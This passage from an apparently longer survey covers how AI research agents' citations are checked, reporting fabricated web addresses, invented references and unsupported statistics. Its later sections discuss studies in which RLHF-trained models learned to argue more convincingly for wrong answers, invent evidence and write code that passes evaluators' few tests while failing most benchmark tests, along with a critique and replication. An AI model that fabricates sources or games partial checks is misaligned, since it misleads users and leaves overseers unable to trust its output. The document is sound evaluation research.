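| It covers all five, and "not found" is a failure | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| It covers all five, and the checker leaves out "not found" | 3 of 4 (75%) |
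| It covers all five, and only a contradiction is a failure | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| It covers all five, "not found" is a failure, and the verifier reads only the start of the source, missing the passage behind sentence 4 | 2 of 5 (40%) |

When checking whether a source supports a claim, it makes sense to count "not found" as a failure, because a reader who opens the source can't confirm the claim there. But the resulting failure rate doesn't measure how many claims are false. Verifiers also have trouble distinguishing "contradicted" from "not found". In *LLMpedia* (2026), a person reviewed 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, and counted 24 contradictions, compared with the verifier's 33.

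Some sentences need no citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) exempts summaries and general knowledge, but not specific facts, and lets a citation in an earlier section cover a later sentence. Without such rules, a checker would lower a report's coverage for every sentence like "The next section discusses costs".

The result also depends on how the checker splits sentences. If a sentence gives a bridge's age, length and design traffic, and the source supports only the first two, the sentence fails when checked as a whole, but two of its three parts pass when checked separately. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) scores the parts separately, because scoring whole sentences rewards unnaturally short ones.

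The last row of the table describes a common shortcut. The human annotators for *MedCite* (2025) read only the abstracts of medical articles, so a finding that appears only in the body of an article would count as unsupported. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that cutting sources off at a fixed length can make the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher.

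### The verifier as an instrument with errors

A verifier can accept a bad citation or reject a good one. Suppose it catches 90% of bad citations but also rejects 30% of good ones. In a report with 90 good citations and 10 bad ones, it flags 27 good and 9 bad, so the report appears to be 36% bad. Someone who knows both error rates can recover the true share u. If F is the share flagged, d the share of bad citations caught and r the share of good citations rejected, then

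F = ud + (1 − u)r, so u = (F − r) / (d − r) = (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10

Real verifiers can make errors of this size. Leung and colleagues tested eight language models as verifiers on 624 pairs of claims and citations, whose labels a person had reviewed. They altered about 60% of the claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date or swapping cause and effect. On average, the verifiers rejected 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the alteration. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claim. All the pairs came from one deliberately difficult report, so the rates may be lower on ordinary reports.

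Goo and colleagues ran five verifiers on scientific answers by four open models, each with and without a literature-search system. The most lenient verifier flagged as few as 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest flagged as many as 18%. On the same answers, the strictest flagged three to six times as many as the most lenient. A published rate of unsupported citations is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which verifier produced it.

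Three verifiers judged the same 300 cited sentences and also disagreed about which citations were bad. The published percentages imply that AttrScore, a small model built for this task, flagged 13, GPT-4o flagged 20, and DeBERTa, a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, flagged 53. Goo and colleagues measure agreement between two verifiers as twice the number of citations both flag, divided by the sum of their flags. AttrScore and GPT-4o had only 5 flagged citations in common, so their agreement was 10/33, or 0.30.

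Much of the disagreement between DeBERTa and AttrScore arises because DeBERTa is stricter. DeBERTa flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, and their agreement was 0.27. Because their lists differed so much in length, it could not have exceeded 0.39. AttrScore and GPT-4o were similarly strict and could have reached 0.79, but their agreement was 0.30, so they seem to measure support differently. However, they flagged so few citations that the interval around 0.30 runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

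The formula for u can't correct these results, because the error rates aren't known for this kind of text. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, DeBERTa rejected 75% of good citations and caught 97% of bad ones. With those rates and the 53 flags, the formula estimates that about −260% of the citations are bad, which is impossible. DeBERTa must therefore reject far fewer good citations in the agents' answers than it does on SciFact. A scorer has to measure a verifier's errors on the kind of report the verifier will check.

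In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a verifier for Chinese legal citations agreed closely with an expert's labels, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In the test by Goo and colleagues, the kappa between pairs of verifiers was 0.22 to 0.26, though a high kappa is hard to get when nearly all the citations are good.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Many verifiers give each citation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the source supports the claim. Someone then has to choose the threshold below which a citation is flagged. Goo and colleagues set this threshold using conformal calibration, which guarantees that it will catch a chosen share of the unsupported citations, on average.

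Suppose the council wants to catch 90% of them and has 25 citations that people have labelled as unsupported. It runs the verifier on these and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For n labelled citations and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in place

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

26 × 0.9 is 23.4, which rounds up to 24, so the threshold is the 24th lowest score. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 25, its score is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the combined ranking. In 24 of those places it falls at or below the threshold, so the chance of catching it is at least 24/26, or 92%. This holds regardless of how accurate the verifier is or how its scores are distributed. Goo and colleagues measured a catch rate of 92% in repeated trials with 25 labelled citations. Using the 90th percentile of the 25 scores without the small-sample correction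 caught only 85%.

The guarantee depends on new unsupported citations resembling the labelled ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using mismatched passages from the same scientific paper, which are easy to spot. When they applied it to claims that people had labelled as unsupported in SciFact, where the source is on the right topic but contradicts the claim, it caught 37% instead of the intended 90%. In a report with 20 unsupported citations of this kind, about 13 would get past the check instead of 2. Raising the threshold to catch 90% of these harder cases would flag about 46% of all the citations in the agents' answers. An agent that learned to write citations the verifier accepts would also break the assumption, because its unsupported citations would no longer resemble the labelled ones.

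The 90% is also an average over possible sets of labelled citations, so an unlucky set of 25 can give a threshold that catches fewer than 90% of bad citations. The guarantee covers only bad citations, so a verifier that gave random scores would satisfy it by flagging about 90% of good and bad citations alike. With the original threshold, Goo and colleagues flagged only 3% to 6% of citations from the two literature-search systems, but that threshold had failed on the harder cases.

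### Quotations that mislead

A citation can pass all these checks and still mislead. Suppose nine surveys put the bridge's traffic at about 14,000 vehicles a day and a tenth puts it at 8,800. An agent that claims the traffic is within the design limit can quote the tenth survey exactly and leave out the other nine. The source exists and supports the claim, so citation precision and coverage are both 100%.

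*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) includes an early description of how an accurate quotation can mislead by leaving out other evidence. The paper's model, GopherCite, answered questions with a quotation from a web page. Software ensured that the quotation was word for word, and people judged whether it was enough to support the answer. But neither the raters nor the model trained on their ratings saw the rest of the page, so they couldn't tell what GopherCite had left out. Menick and colleagues note that a study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. They suggest having a second agent search for evidence against the claim.

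Requiring a quotation can favor a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, which raters accepted as support. A page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow would have been hard to find. On a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. Some true claims, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, also lack a short supporting quotation.

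### Which parts of a citation can be scored

A stated confidence can be scored only if someone can settle the outcome as 1 or 0. Whether a source exists can be settled this way, and software can check most of its bibliographic details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), simple text matching settled 94.1% of the bibliographic fields. The rest required judgment, for instance when an entry gave a preprint's identifier instead of the published version's. An agent could therefore state a probability that its source exists and get a Brier score, with few disputes over the outcome.

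An agent's confidence that a source supports its claim is usually scored against a verifier's verdict, which may be wrong. If a verifier accepts 70% of good citations and 10% of bad ones, an agent that is 90% sure its citation is good gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 64%, the chance that the verifier will accept it (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1). A scorer who knows both rates can convert this back to 90%, since (0.64 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.90. A scorer with the wrong rates will get the wrong answer, and developers who use the verdicts as a reward will train the agent on the verifier's errors. Leung and colleagues warn that a verifier that rejects many good citations could lead an agent to cite too little.

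Nobody has a comparable outcome for checking whether an agent chose its sources fairly, because that depends on what it left out. Researchers can detect a bias across many choices if they control the options. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models each chose up to ten papers from random sets of thirty, and their choices concentrated on the same few. Eight human experts who chose from the same sets showed no comparable shared preference. The researchers could detect this only because they knew all thirty papers in each set, while the reader of an agent's report usually sees only the papers the agent picked.

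## How often agents' citations hold up

A citation's web address is the easiest part to test in bulk. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) opened the addresses that ten commercial models and research agents gave when answering 100 research questions. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the addresses were dead, meaning the site returned an error or the connection failed.

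A dead address may once have worked, so the researchers looked up each one in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted an address as fabricated if the archive held no copy of the page. By this test, each system fabricated between 3% and 13% of its addresses.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research fabricated 13.3% of its web addresses, the highest rate, and gave 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's research agent fabricated 3.5% and gave 41 per question, and about two thirds of its dead addresses had archived copies. Together, the two agents fabricated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a simpler search. The agents' higher combined rate is mostly due to Gemini, which supplied 73% of their addresses. OpenAI's agent fabricated a smaller share than the simpler systems did on average.

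Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, but the archive doesn't hold every page, and real pages it never copied are counted as fabricated, which pushes the rates up. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, ran a similar test on conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The test classed 0.3% to 2% of the cited addresses as fabricated, depending on the platform. For ChatGPT, 97% of the addresses classed as fabricated (3,190 of 3,277) had appeared in its own search results. Search engines rarely return pages that never existed, so many of these were probably real pages missing from the archive.

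### Letting agents check their own links

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that tests a web address and reports whether it is live, dead with an archived copy, or probably fabricated. The models answered 435 questions and could replace bad addresses over several rounds. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method depends on the model acting on the results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses still didn't work.

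The share of bad addresses left after correction is probably higher than these figures suggest. The program couldn't classify about 20% of the final addresses from GPT-5.1 and Claude, because of timeouts, paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were neither live nor merely blocked, which would add about two percentage points. The published figures also conflict, because the paper reports more fabricated addresses than dead ones for GPT-5.1 (1.8% fabricated) and Gemini (0.5%), although it defines every fabricated address as dead.

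The program tests only whether a page opens, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

### Invented references in conference papers

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked the bibliographies of accepted papers at four computer science conferences. It searched several databases for each reference, then searched the web for any not found there. A reference failed if the work didn't exist or its author list was substantially wrong, but not if only the year or venue was wrong. Usually, fewer than 1% of references failed. But roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented.

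The two figures are compatible because a paper has many references. If a paper has 60 and each has a 0.6% chance of failing independently, the chance that at least two fail is

1 − 0.994⁶⁰ − 60 × 0.006 × 0.994⁵⁹ ≈ 5%

Failures also cluster, and some bibliographies contained five or more.

People submitted these papers, so the figures don't measure an agent's error rate. An author may have deleted most of a model's invented references before submission, or may have garbled a reference without using a model. Still, the increase at several of the conferences since ChatGPT's release suggests that language models are a large part of the cause. Other fields of computing show the same trend. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most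 recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references at a computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 a year later.

Automatic counts of invented references can be far too high. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 suspicious references, but human checks confirmed only 30 as invented. Software often garbles references when it extracts text from a paper, so *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) treats partial matches to real works as probable extraction errors and counts only references with almost no match as likely inventions.

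### Support for the claim

Agents often cite real sources that don't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues compared 14 models, each with a web search tool, on 130 research questions. The table shows the share of each model's citations that passed each test, with the models ordered by how often their sources supported the claim. The last column gives the share of questions for which the model produced a report with usable citations.

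| Model | Link works | Source is on topic | Source supports claim | Questions answered with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% | 93% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% | 97% |
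| Pixtral Large | 100% | 65% | 51% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 61% | 34% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84% | 69% | 24% | 40% |

Even when a citation links to a working page on the right topic, the page often doesn't support the claim. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 94% led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claim.

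These support figures are probably too low. The researchers, at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, used a language model as the judge. They adjusted it after reading 50 to 100 of its verdicts but published no error rates for it. Suppose it wrongly rejected 30% of good citations, within the range Leung and colleagues found for other verifiers, and accepted 10% of bad ones. The true share of good citations for GPT-5.4 would then be (0.477 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or about 63%. These error rates can't hold for Claude Opus 4.5, because at most 70% of its citations would then have passed, and 77% did.

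The strict scoring rules also lower the figures, since they count "not found" as a failure and apply one citation to all the uncited sentences before it. For the topic test, the judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each source. The paper doesn't say whether the same limit applied to the support test. If it did, it would have lowered those scores further.

### More searching and less support

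Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make before it wrote its report.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations that support the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic at every depth. The researchers attribute the fall to models having more trouble tracking which fact came from which source when they have many sources.

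The evidence for a decline is much stronger for GPT-5.4 than for Claude. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each depth, but its percentages imply minimum sample sizes. GPT-5.4's samples could be as small as 14 citations at 2 calls and 120 at 150 calls, but even then, a fall from 11 of 14 to 20 of 120 would be far too large to put down to chance. Claude's could be as small as 5 and 19, and a fall from 4 of 5 to 11 of 19 could easily be chance, although its scores also declined fairly steadily in between.

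A report can be just as useful with a lower share of supported citations. An agent that can search 150 times may cite more sources and make more obscure claims. With the smallest sample sizes consistent with GPT's percentages, the number of supported citations rises from 11 to 20 while their share falls. If the longer reports had more uncited sentences before each citation, the scoring rule alone would have lowered the share.

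### Where the error enters

In many research agents, searchers collect and summarize web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examined three open-source systems built in roughly this way, on 20 research questions. Citations supported 59% of the claims made by Nvidia's AI-Q, 29% of those made by MS-Agent and 7% of those made by TrajectoryKit.

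For each faulty sentence, the method compares the orchestrator's output with the text the orchestrator received. If the fault was already in that text, the method repeats the comparison for the agent that supplied it. The method attributed 85% of the faults in AI-Q's reports, 53% in MS-Agent's and all in TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator.

The orchestrator's share of the errors in AI-Q is surprisingly high, given that it made mistakes in 31% of its own sentences and the researchers made them in 71% of theirs. One reason is that many of the researchers' faulty notes never reached the report. The method also works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so when both agents got a sentence wrong, it counts the error as the orchestrator's alone.

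About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's faults were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or relying on a note that had no source. The other 30% were statements that the text it received didn't support. MS-Agent sometimes cited another agent's internal notes, which a reader can't open. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the faults were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator often invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

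Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sentences. AI-Q's searchers summarized all the pages from a search together and made mistakes in 62% of theirs. This fits Onweller and colleagues' explanation of the effect of search depth, though the systems also ran on different models.

Two fixes for AI-Q were tested on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of the research agents' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised coverage from about 65% to 70%, but the standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so that gain may be due to chance. Citation precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction. A language model judged the sentences, and its labels matched people's for 76% of a sample of 50.

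### Claims without a citation

A claim without a citation may still rest on a source the agent read. Amani and colleagues split chatbot answers into single claims and looked for support in the cited pages, then in pages the search had returned but the answer didn't cite. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, these uncited pages supported 14% to 53% of all claims. A language model with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 1 to 5. The table gives the mean ratings in the donated conversations. Each platform had a different judge, so only ratings in the same column are comparable.

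| Where the support was | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the citation beside the claim | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| In another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| In a search result the answer didn't cite | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| Nowhere in the search results | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Claims based on uncited search results were about as accurate as cited claims. Claims with no support in the search results were rated lowest on every platform, though the uncertainty for Claude is too large to confirm a difference. A missing citation is therefore weaker evidence of error than a lack of support in the search results. In a separate test of GPT-5.3 through OpenAI's API, however, claims from uncited search results scored 2.88, while claims with a citation beside them scored 3.47.

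The method may explain some of the gap. The judge searched the web, so it could more easily confirm a claim that appears on many pages. The chatbot's own search was also more likely to find support for such a claim.

### Numbers in papers that agents write

When an agent runs an experiment and writes a paper about it, the source of each number is a file on the agent's computer. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems and submitted a paper for each problem, with all their working files. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a checker to test whether each number in a paper came from the experiment it was supposed to describe.

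The checker finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It scores each entry by how many words its name and location share with the sentence or table cell where the number appears. It then repeats the search with ten decoys, nearby wrong values such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for 0.4583. It certifies a number only if its score is high enough and beats the scores of all ten decoys. One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, and the checker certified it because a result file listed 0.87487 under "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The checker didn't certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

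The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in papers by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. It certified between 8% and 17% for the seven other agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.

Most of the numbers that the checker didn't certify were nevertheless traceable. The researchers compared 211 reported results with the agents' files by hand:

| What people found | Checker certified it | Checker did not certify it |
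|---|---|---|
| The number comes from the right result | 78 | 80 |
| The number belongs to another result, or is in no file | 7 | 46 |

A reader who trusted every certified number would be right 92% of the time, but 80 of the 126 uncertified numbers were also supported. The checker misses traceable numbers when a sentence contains several results, when the files contain many similar values, or when an entry has an uninformative name. A number that is in no file may still be true, because the agent may have calculated it while writing or taken it from an earlier paper. Certification doesn't prove that a number is true, since the experiment behind it may be flawed.

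Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but referred to something else. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another presented a running time of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier of 1.57. A check that only looks for the value in the files would miss these errors, and in the samples it accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. A language model given the same evidence as the human labellers also accepted 19 of the 47.

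The gap between the OpenAI agents and the others may partly reflect how easily the checker can match their files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this because, among the traceable numbers they labelled by hand, the checker had certified 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the other agents. But they had deliberately drawn about 40% of the sample from certified numbers, which makes the two shares more similar. Across all agents, the checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers. For GPT-6 Astra, it must certify about 70% or more, since it certified 76% of all the numbers and about 92% of the checker's certificates are correct. Astra's average also comes from only four papers with 113 numbers.

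The checker's results correlated only weakly with the official judge's integrity scores (rank correlation 0.22 across 99 submissions). Claude Opus 5.5, for example, passed about 93% of the judge's integrity criteria in the papers that the checker examined, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. For each paper, the judge applied two or three criteria about tracing numbers, so it looked mainly at headline results, while the checker examined an average of about 150 numbers in each of Opus 5.5's papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly and documents the rest less well, but they haven't tested this on a labelled sample of its papers.

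### Why published rates differ so widely

The same agent can have very different citation failure rates, depending on what researchers count as a failure. In the comparison by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4's failure rate is 0% for dead links but 52% for lack of support.

Small choices in a test can also change the result. GPT-5.1 took 18% of its citations from Reddit, which limits automated visits. Rao and colleagues counted those pages as live after checking some by hand, which gave the model a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.1's in the main test, at 9.4%, but lower with the link-checking program and a fifth of the questions, at 4.9% compared with 16.0%.

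Results also depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the research submissions with the official instructions. It passed 12 on integrity, and the official judge had passed 6 of the same 30. Both judges gave the OpenAI agents the lowest failure rates and the open-weight models the highest, so the ranking varied less between judges than the rates did.

The share of dead links also varies by subject. In the main test by Rao and colleagues, 4% of the web addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited in answers about mathematics were dead, compared with 17% in answers about health care and medicine.

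The models in these studies also span about two years of releases. The fabrication rates of 3% to 13% come mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025, and none of the studies of web citations above tested a model released after May 2026. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but they traced numbers to the agents' own files, not to web pages.

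## Whether agents learn to build arguments that persuade but are unreliable

An argument can be weak even if every claim and citation in it scores well. Agents often deliver a chain of claims, in which later claims depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent argues in twenty steps that the county council should replace its bridge. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

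This weakness would not show up in the agent's record. If the agent makes ten such arguments and states 95% confidence in every step, about 190 of the 200 steps will be right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But on average, fewer than four of the ten arguments will be without an error. To get nine of the ten arguments right, the agent would need a 99.5% chance of being right at each step.

Without independence, the chance that all the steps are right can lie anywhere from 0 to 95%. If all twenty steps fail in the same 5% of cases, perhaps because they rest on one traffic survey, the argument is sound in the other 95%. If no two steps ever fail together, their failures fill 20 × 5% = 100% of the cases and the argument is never sound. (The conclusion can still be true, since the bridge may need replacing for a reason the agent never mentioned.)

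Spot checks reveal little about a long argument. If one of twenty steps is flawed, a reader who checks three at random has a 15% chance of finding the flaw. If each step instead has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 36%. Checking three steps and finding them right raises that chance to only 42% (0.95¹⁷).

### Rules for combining links

The table applies five rules to the twenty-step argument. The last two rows give the chance that at least one of two arguments for the same conclusion is sound.

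| Rule | When it is exact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the chances of the steps | Errors are independent | 36% |
| Take the chance of the weakest step | All steps fail in the same cases | 95% |
| Add up the chances of error and subtract from 100% | No two steps fail together | 0% |
| Combine two separate arguments | All errors are independent | 59% |
| Combine two arguments that share ten steps | All errors are independent, but the shared steps fail in both | 50% |

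The weakest-link rule gives an upper limit, because an argument can't be sound more often than its least reliable step is right. Several arguments for the same conclusion can be more reliable than one. If n independent arguments each fail with probability p, they all fail with probability pⁿ. For two arguments that each have a 64% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.64², or 41%, so the chance that at least one holds is 59%. The gain shrinks as the arguments share more steps.

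*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) combines the weakest-link rule with corroboration. The method comes from classical Muslim scholars, who judged reports about the Prophet Muhammad partly by grading every person who had passed them on. In Raja's system the transmitters are sources, text extractors and models. For each subject, a transmitter gets one of four grades, from "reliable" to "rejected", and a claim gets the lowest grade in its chain. A second chain can raise that grade, up to a limit, if it is good enough itself and shares no transmitter, model family or original source with the first.

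Grades avoid false precision, but the lowest grade in a chain doesn't account for the chain's length. A claim that passes through twenty reliable transmitters gets the same grade as one that passes through just one. If "reliable" means right 95% of the time, the longer chain carries the claim without error only 36% of the time. Raja acknowledges part of this problem, noting that two passes through the same lossy step are worse than one, but the software doesn't yet penalize repeated passes.

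Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, some of them deliberately corrupted. It blocked every claim that had passed through a rejected transmitter. It also used audits to assign suitable grades to three of the four transmitters. It never graded the worst one, which corrupted 18% of the claims it handled, because too few of those claims were in the audited sample. In the main comparison, the system approved no corrupted claims, but it approved at most 4.8% of all claims because its content checker couldn't verify most of the text. Two unrelated sources that repeat the same old mistake would still pass the independence test.

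### Why training might favor such arguments

An agent could produce a weak chain by accident. The argument that training would make such chains more common, and more convincing, has four premises:

1. An evaluator's belief determines the agent's reward. This is true by design in RLHF, which rewards human approval or a model's prediction of it. It is false when a program tests the answer itself, although such a program usually ignores the reasons the agent gives.
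2. The evaluator checks only part of the output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found in a pilot study that people judging a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem. Partial checks can still be enough if the agent can't predict them and the penalty is large. If a random check catches a flaw 15% of the time, hiding the flaw stops paying once the penalty exceeds about 5.7 times the gain.
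3. Convincing the evaluator is sometimes easier than being right. An agent that can't find the 1971 design report can still write a plausible paragraph about the bridge's design traffic. The premise fails when the right answer is within the agent's reach and evaluators accept right answers much more often than wrong ones.
4. Training strengthens whichever behavior earns more. That is how reinforcement learning works, but it can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally. If the model almost never writes a convincing argument for a wrong answer, or if honest arguments earn just as much, training may not go in that direction.

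If these premises hold, the problem can also reinforce itself. Let a be the share of the agent's answers that are right, and suppose evaluators accept a share A of its right answers and F of its wrong ones. Its average reward is

aA + (1 − a)F

Suppose an agent is rewarded each time evaluators accept one of its answers. Half its answers are right, and evaluators accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, or 65% overall. If the wrong answers become more convincing and evaluators accept 70% of them, overall acceptance rises to 75%, even though half the answers are still wrong. A right answer is then only 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, down from 30.

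### The first direct evidence

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge whether the answers were right, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. They also paid 10 students with programming experience to judge whether the programs were right, with ten minutes and the ability to run the code.

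The training used three stand-ins for human approval. One was a model that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and another was a model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. The third, used for programs, was a reward of 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. That reward correlated with the students' judgments almost as strongly as those judgments correlated with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63).

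| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments by evaluators, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

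Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the reading task with general preferences, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, close to what guessing between two options would achieve. The approval figures come from questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

On the reading questions, the evaluators' error rate rose, reaching 58.5% with imitated judgments, which is worse than guessing. Greater leniency toward all answers doesn't explain this either, because when half the answers are right, accepting more right and wrong answers alike adds about as many correct judgments as wrong ones. The evaluators also tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's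 (558 seconds compared with 540).

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more coherent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model defended one answer throughout, and its logical errors were subtler. Both models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's more convincing. In one programming problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

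Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the experiment covered only two tasks with short time limits. The programming result comes from just ten evaluators and is barely significant (p = 0.049). People with more time, or with help from a critic, might have caught more errors.

### A failed replication

The most serious objection is that the models did not receive most of each passage during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task and found that it cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions for them and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The models that supplied the reward received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument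 for sounding right but could not check it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences after fixing these faults. They gave the full passages to both the model and the reward model, used the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they again shortened the passages for the model and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the passages.

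Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that a reward model without access to the passage is like a person without time to read it. The critics answer that the original paper never mentions these restrictions and presents its training as standard practice.

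The original experiment is still informative about agents that can't find the right answer. For most questions, the model could be right only by luck, so making a more convincing argument was almost the only way to earn more reward. A deployed agent is in the same position when the source it needs is missing, but not when it can read the source. The replication shows that with the full passage, training can improve accuracy instead.

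In their replication, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the test with human evaluators, so it's unknown whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong became more convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming model. Its software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if the cutoffs explained most of the programming result.

### Selecting for persuasion

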